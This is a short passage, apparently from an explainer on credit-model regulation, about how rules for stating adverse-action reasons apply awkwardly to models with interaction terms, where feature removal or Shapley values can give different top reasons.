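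Models with interactions are harder to fit into these rules. If a credit model had a joint term like the one for location and device, each factor would not have separate points to compare with an average. A lender could calculate scores by removing features or by using Shapley values, and the top reasons might differ. The commentary accepts other methods that give "substantially similar" results to the two it names, but a lender can't apply either named method to such a model without first deciding how to divide the joint term.
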